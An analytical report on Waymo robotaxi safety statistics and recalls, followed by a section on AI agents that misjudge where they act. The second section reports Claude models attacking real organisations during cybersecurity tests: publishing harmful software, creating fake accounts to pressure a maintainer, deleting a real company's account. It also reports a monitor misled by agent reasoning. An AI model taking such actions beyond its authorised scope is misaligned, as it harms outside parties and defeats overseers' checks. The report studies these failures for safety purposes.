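Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it has not driven far enough to compare them with human driving. There is a simple rule for how far is enough. If deaths happen independently at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of none in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*). This falls to 5 percent when *rN* is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. With no deaths in *N* miles, the 95 percent upper bound is therefore:

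*r* ≤ 3/*N*

The IIHS study found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. With no crashes observed, the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate is about 3/50 million, or 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's record was therefore compatible with a rate nearly three times the human rate. Average human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

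A fleet needs about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the bound below 2.2 per 100 million. The national death rate is lower, roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles in recent years, partly because it includes freeways. A fleet would need 250 million miles without a death to bring the bound below that rate. The two rates aren't interchangeable, because the IIHS figure counts each vehicle in a fatal crash and the national one counts deaths.

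Waymo has now passed both distances, but the rule assumes that nobody has died. Each fatal crash raises the bound.

| Fatal crashes | Upper bound after 50 million miles | Upper bound after 271 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 15.5 | 2.9 |

The bounds are per 100 million miles, so a fleet that has driven 271 million miles could show that its rate is below the human rate of 2.2 only if it had been in at most one fatal crash. Any or all of Waymo's three crashes with serious injury or death may have been fatal, and that count excludes any crashes whose police reports Waymo hasn't obtained.

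A very safe fleet could fail this test by bad luck. If its true rate were 80 percent below the human one, it would average 1.2 fatal crashes in 271 million miles and have two or more about a third of the time. The reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't measure that rate, because the causes of fatal crashes may differ from those of less severe ones.

### Closed freeway lanes

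In the Phoenix area, Waymo cars passed ramp closure signs and drove into construction zones once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo's safety committee began reviewing those events on April 20, according to the company's filing with NHTSA. Waymo's cars were still using Bay Area freeways four weeks later, on May 18, when seven of them drove between cones into a construction zone near San Francisco.

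After the May incidents Waymo stopped driving on freeways, and on June 8 it decided on a recall. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's letter to the company, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo promised software that would avoid construction zones and detect when a car was already inside one. The second function matters because a car that misses the first cones should still be able to detect the zone from the workers and machinery around it.

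The update began on June 16 and the cars returned to freeways on June 25, according to a copy of the agency's recall entry, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). In early November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless testing and operation, barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. In a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026), the department stressed that workers, vehicles and equipment were present in the zones and that the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and fixes. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

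By November 17, Waymo had paused freeway driving across the country. It had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The rest of the service could therefore continue much as before.

Waymo then filed two more recalls. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, summarises the company's account from press reports. Waymo said that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, that nobody had reported a collision or injury, and that it was still developing a remedy. It described the recalls as a standard part of its safety approach.

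Both accounts can be accurate, because Waymo is describing what has happened so far and the DMV is describing what could happen to a road worker. The DMV's account is more relevant to deciding whether the cars should be on a freeway, because a handful of incidents without injuries reveals very little about the risk. The Arizona and California entries described above total 16. By the same reasoning as for deaths, 16 entries without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 17 percent, or about one in six. The limit could be higher, because this calculation assumes the entries were independent, and 12 of the first 13 took place on just two days.

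"Unusual circumstances" is also a weak defence, because planned construction is a normal part of freeway driving and six of the entries were into construction zones that the authorities had scheduled.

### Police who direct traffic

The second November recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. According to one report in the register, Waymo had already installed the update for it.

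The DMV's freeway order cites a related incident, in which a Waymo car appeared to try to get past a California Highway Patrol traffic break. In a traffic break, a patrol car holds back all the traffic behind it, for example so that workers can clear debris. Overtaking would be sensible if the patrol car were just a slow vehicle, so the system has to recognise that the officer is directing traffic to stay behind.

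An independent review found that some robotaxis can respond to police gestures, but that doesn't mean they do so reliably. Crash records can't show how reliable they are, because they leave out cases where a car ignores an officer without crashing.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. A software update that was supposed to improve Waymo's cars caused them to pass such buses.

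Waymo's cars had long included features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025 the company widely installed a software version with a new way of predicting what other vehicles were going to do. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the new software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, so the car drove on to clear the road.

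Two reasonable functions therefore combined to produce a hazard, as in Leveson's account of accidents in which every component works. The hazard would have been hard to find by testing the prediction software alone, because the predictions could have been more accurate on average and still had this effect.

Waymo traced the first known case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus to September 22, decided on October 30 to make an urgent fix, and finished installing it on November 17. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. The recall filing lists 12 citations and no collisions, and says the sensors for avoiding pedestrians kept working throughout. Waymo believed the fix made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

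Austin's school district disagreed that the problem was over. The Robot Report wrote that the district had recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The five later passes were in November, so some may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

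The NTSB is investigating incidents in which Waymo robotaxis passed school buses, including two in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026. In at least one incident, a remote worker in Michigan misidentified a school bus, according to Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. A correction to the driving software would not have prevented that mistake.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the reported incidents occurred after November 17, 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

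This may be less serious than it sounds, because the faulty version was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year has passed since. If 12 cars had passed a bus in the first two months and 13 in the following year, most incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have dropped by more than 80 percent. Summer holidays and a growing fleet complicate the comparison. However, a recall is supposed to remove a defect, and Wilson reports that NHTSA wants proof that a remedy eliminates the risk.

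Waymo replies that it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to see the pass and report it. The first known pass led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. The number of passes in the company's records, divided by the number of stopped buses its cars encountered, would be much better evidence. Comparing that rate across cities would also show whether the fix has worked equally well in each.

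### How both can be true

An average crash rate hides danger in rare situations because they account for so few miles. Suppose one mile in 100,000 runs through a closed lane, where the cars crash 1,000 times as often as human drivers do on average. Everywhere else, the cars match Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The human rate is 3.77, so the closed lanes add 3.77 × 1,000/100,000, or about 0.04, for a total of 0.71. The fleet would still have 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, yet be extremely dangerous to road workers. Similarly, a pooled estimate hid a detector's weakness in fog.

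Waymo's averages reflect its known failures even less than this. The closed lanes were on freeways, which the comparison leaves out. The cars that passed school buses were on streets it includes, but they hit nobody, so they added no crashes.

Pooling over time has a similar effect. Waymo combines all its driverless miles, across many versions of the software. Suppose one bad version had doubled the injury rate for 20 million miles before engineers replaced it. It would have caused about 13 extra crashes, and the reduction in the table would have fallen from 82 to 81 percent. The average is good evidence that the fleet has prevented injuries so far, but it would change too slowly to reveal a problem with the latest update.

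Waymo's repeated failures are evidence of how well it finds a weakness, fixes it and checks the fix, and the record is mixed. It found the school bus problem in its own data within weeks, and it updated thousands of cars faster than any carmaker could repair that many by hand. But its fix for closed lanes failed after it put cars back on freeways.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, complained that people have expected autonomous vehicles to be "flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes tens of thousands of deaths (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). He is right that a single mistake should not outweigh a large reduction in injuries. His argument is weaker when a mistake recurs after a company has declared it fixed, particularly if every car in the fleet can make it.

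The average is also the wrong number for deciding where the cars may drive. Banning the whole fleet because of problems with closed freeway lanes would probably cause more injuries than it prevented, since many passengers would switch to human drivers. Banning the cars only from freeways would do much less harm, and the figures for city streets are not a reason to oppose it.

School buses are a harder case. Local officials asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools when students arrive and leave, and the company refused. If such a ban shifted a million miles of driving to people, the average difference between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers would mean about three more injury crashes. But that average covers all streets and hours, and children getting off a bus are a small part of that traffic. The decision depends on how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each pass school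 buses, per bus encountered, and neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published that comparison for the current software.

The 3/*N* rule gives a rough estimate of how much testing would show that a fix works. Waymo would need about 3,000 approaches to closed lanes without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. The closures would have to vary, because driving past the same one 3,000 times would only repeat a single test. While the cars stay off the freeways, recordings and simulations could supply much of that variety if they include layouts unlike the ones in Phoenix and Burlingame.

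## Software agents that misjudge where they are acting

A software agent can misjudge which computer systems it may act on, much as a robotaxi misjudges which part of the road it may use when it drives between the cones into a closed lane. These agents are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, reading the results and choosing the next command, often for hours with nobody watching. In several tests, agents attacked real organisations' systems while writing in their reasoning that the systems were simulated or part of the exercise.

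### Agents on the wrong network

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined four of these incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Each began as a security exercise in which a Claude model had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model could attack. They described it as having no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

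In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside machines installed, and then entered a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept calling the internet a simulation. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for only 1 percent of its actions.

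Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. The other main problem it names is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The model misjudged both its surroundings and its own circumstances, so both senses of situational awareness apply.

An agent can hold a wrong conclusion indefinitely if it explains away each piece of evidence against it. Suppose an agent starts 99 percent sure that it is in a simulation, which is reasonable if its operator has told it so, and that each result it receives is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the results are independent, five of them should raise the probability that it is on the real internet from 1 to 91 percent. If the agent instead treats each result as a realistic detail of the simulation, its estimate stays at 1 percent.

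Anthropic published its first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, in July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. At the time, Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly described the internet as simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

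Better evidence did not reliably lead to better actions either. Anthropic replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software and made the internet look more real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the software by its original route. The driving models that described a closed lane and then planned a path into it had a similar gap between reasoning and action.

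A reminder limiting the model to the systems named in its task stopped it in 90 percent of replays when nothing came after the reminder, but in only 40 percent when three more turns of the model's own activity followed. A single line at the start of a 30-hour run is therefore weak protection.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified its target as a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. Further evidence that the company was real hardly changed its behaviour. A notice denying access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's system from 69 to 23 percent, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

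A working command to end the task might have prevented some of the harm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to end it, but another configuration error had disabled the command. The model tried seven more times. In a separate incident, an unreleased research model looked for other targets after its original one shut down. When Anthropic replayed that incident with a working command, the model ended the task every time within four turns of losing its target.

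Anthropic found no single cause in its training, but suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training tasks are simulated. That would be a form of distribution shift, since an assumption that is usually correct in training becomes dangerous on a live network. Anthropic also removed some training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish, and now considers removing them a mistake.

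Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they correctly stated in their reasoning that the environment was a simulation, so it is hard to tell how often they would do the same on a real network.

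The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, although its testers had deliberately enabled internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the model submitted harmful code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, though AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. AISI acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the incident, according to The Record.

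In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice is sound because the same reasoning also appeared when there was no simulation.

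### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

Each of Anthropic's four incidents involved a single agent, but adding other agents to check its work may not make it safer. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where a safety goal conflicted with a business goal, and found that teams often did worse.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, half the cases at best, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to favour one.

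Another task was to build a news recommender that would attract many views while avoiding misinformation, although the most popular articles were mostly false. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The table shows how many percentage points the teams' average safety scores fell below those of a single agent.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Misinformation avoided |
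|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on a different task. In a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, teams running on Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower on ethics than a single agent, but the gap was smaller for most other models.

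Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a shared problem to the others. Agents that wrote only one part of the program often never ran the finished version on real data, so they did not discover that it missed patients. Those that discovered the harm were less likely than an agent working alone to try to fix it. Differences in whether any agent tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix accounted for 84 percent of the sepsis gap. For the recommender, they accounted for only 16 percent of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant.

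Even the sepsis figure needs caution, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. They also had another Claude model identify the behaviours in the transcripts after giving it each run's final result. The model had to support each finding with a quotation, but the result could still have influenced which behaviours it identified.

The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. With both measures, the share of sepsis cases caught was 32 percentage points higher than with an ordinary team, compared with 24 points higher for a single agent. For the recommender, the two measures closed about two thirds of the gap. Group chats, mutual reviews and telling every programmer to take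 responsibility did not help reliably.

An agent can also score high on safety by being cautious in every situation, since a program that treats every patient catches every case. The specification did not make agents test more often, so it seems to have worked partly by making them more cautious. All the models came from Anthropic, so the specification may work differently on other developers' models.

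### Measuring recovery as well as success

An agent's final result may not show how much trouble it had along the way. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) proposes ways to measure this for embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body. It applies an adapted version of Woods's ideas about resilience to 400 simulated household tasks, such as finding and moving objects. The researchers changed the state of the room or its objects, reworded instructions, and increased the severity of these disturbances.

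Their measure of recovery covers the period from a disturbance until the agent is performing acceptably again:

recovery cost = sum over the recovery steps of (time taken / normal time × excess effort) / normal work remaining

If recovery takes five steps at twice the normal time, with an excess effort of 3 and 10 units of work remaining, the cost is 5 × 2 × 3 / 10, or 3. A second measure, instability, is the largest change in the agent's behaviour relative to the size of a disturbance. Stress capacity is the highest level of stress, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which performance remains acceptable. The table shows five of the ten methods tested.

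| Method | Success rate | Recovery cost | Instability | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeeded almost equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost was nearly five times CoPAL's. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost but failed most of its tasks. A change intended to help agents under stress raised task completion from 83 to 92 percent, but it also raised recovery cost from 37 to 100.

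Stress capacity can hide a safety problem because it depends on the average of an agent's worst few ratios of performance to requirement. Suppose the average covers the worst two. An agent that breaks safety constraints 1.7 times as much as the limit allows has a safety ratio of 0.6. If its next-worst ratio is 1.5, the average is 1.05 and the agent passes. A separate limit on safety violations would prevent this. The researchers leave tests on physical robots to future work.

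### A position on resistance and resilience

In *R2AI*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems need both resistance, the ability to withstand known threats, and resilience, the ability to recover from unforeseen ones and adapt. Their position paper proposes a design in which a fast model would screen inputs and outputs, a slower one would reason about difficult cases, and a simulated attacker would keep testing both.

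They also prove that a system will remain safe if it starts safe and every update keeps it safe. The logic is valid, but they assume that a process exists to keep every update safe, which is the hard part. If each update had a 99 percent chance of preserving safety, independently of the others, a system would have only a 37 percent chance of remaining safe through 100 updates. A single update caused Waymo's school bus problem.

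Sun and colleagues allow for such failures with a procedure that halts an unsafe system, redefines its safety limits and restarts it from a verified version. The procedure could repair the software but not reverse harm the system had already done.

### Agents compared with vehicles

None of these studies compares software agents with vehicles. Srinivasan and colleagues compare agent teams with human groups, including bystanders in an emergency, while Sun and colleagues use the immune system as their model. The comparisons below are therefore this report's inferences, although the evidence about agents and about vehicles comes from the sources.

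| Vehicle | Software agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Permission to use certain systems and data | Permissions may not show whether a system is real or simulated. |
| Pulling over or asking remote staff | Pausing to ask, or ending the task | A paused agent doesn't block a road, but it may leave work half finished. |
| Monitor that checks the planner's commands | Monitor that checks the agent's commands | The agent's written reasoning can mislead the monitor. |
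| Safe set calculated from speed and braking | No equivalent | No physical model predicts what a command will do. |

Permissions, like a design domain, protect people only if something enforces them. Opus 4.7 could reach a company's system and took that as a sign that it was allowed to attack it, like a car that treats a gap between cones as an open lane. A network that blocked the agent's access to every system outside the exercise would prevent the harm even if the agent's reasoning were wrong.

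Pausing should usually be easier for a software agent than for a car. When Anthropic interrupted a replay to ask Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be a real outside system, the model estimated 5 percent, then lowered the figure when asked why it was continuing. Suppose that stopping an exercise unnecessarily does 1 unit of harm and attacking a real company does 1,000. Stopping is then better whenever the chance that the target is real exceeds about 0.1 percent.

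A monitor can make the same mistake as the agent it checks, much as a car's guard and planner can depend on the same faulty camera. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When the monitor did not see the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. But the same monitor caught the research model's attack only because that model's reasoning mentioned the harm. An operator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate any action flagged in either run.

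The lack of a physical model is harder to overcome, because a command's effect depends on the system that receives it. Deleting an account is harmless in an exercise but may be irreversible in a real company, and Opus 4.7 did delete an account at a real company. Engineers can require a person's approval before an agent deletes, publishes or pays for anything, but this would not prevent harms such as reading private messages, which nobody can undo.

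Copies of an agent, like cars in a fleet, can also all make the same mistake. In all four separate runs that made up the Opus 4.7 incident, the model mistook the same real company for its fictional target. A second copy of the same model is therefore a weak check on the first. A model from another company might be a better check, but Järviniemi and colleagues' results suggest that it could make the same mistake.
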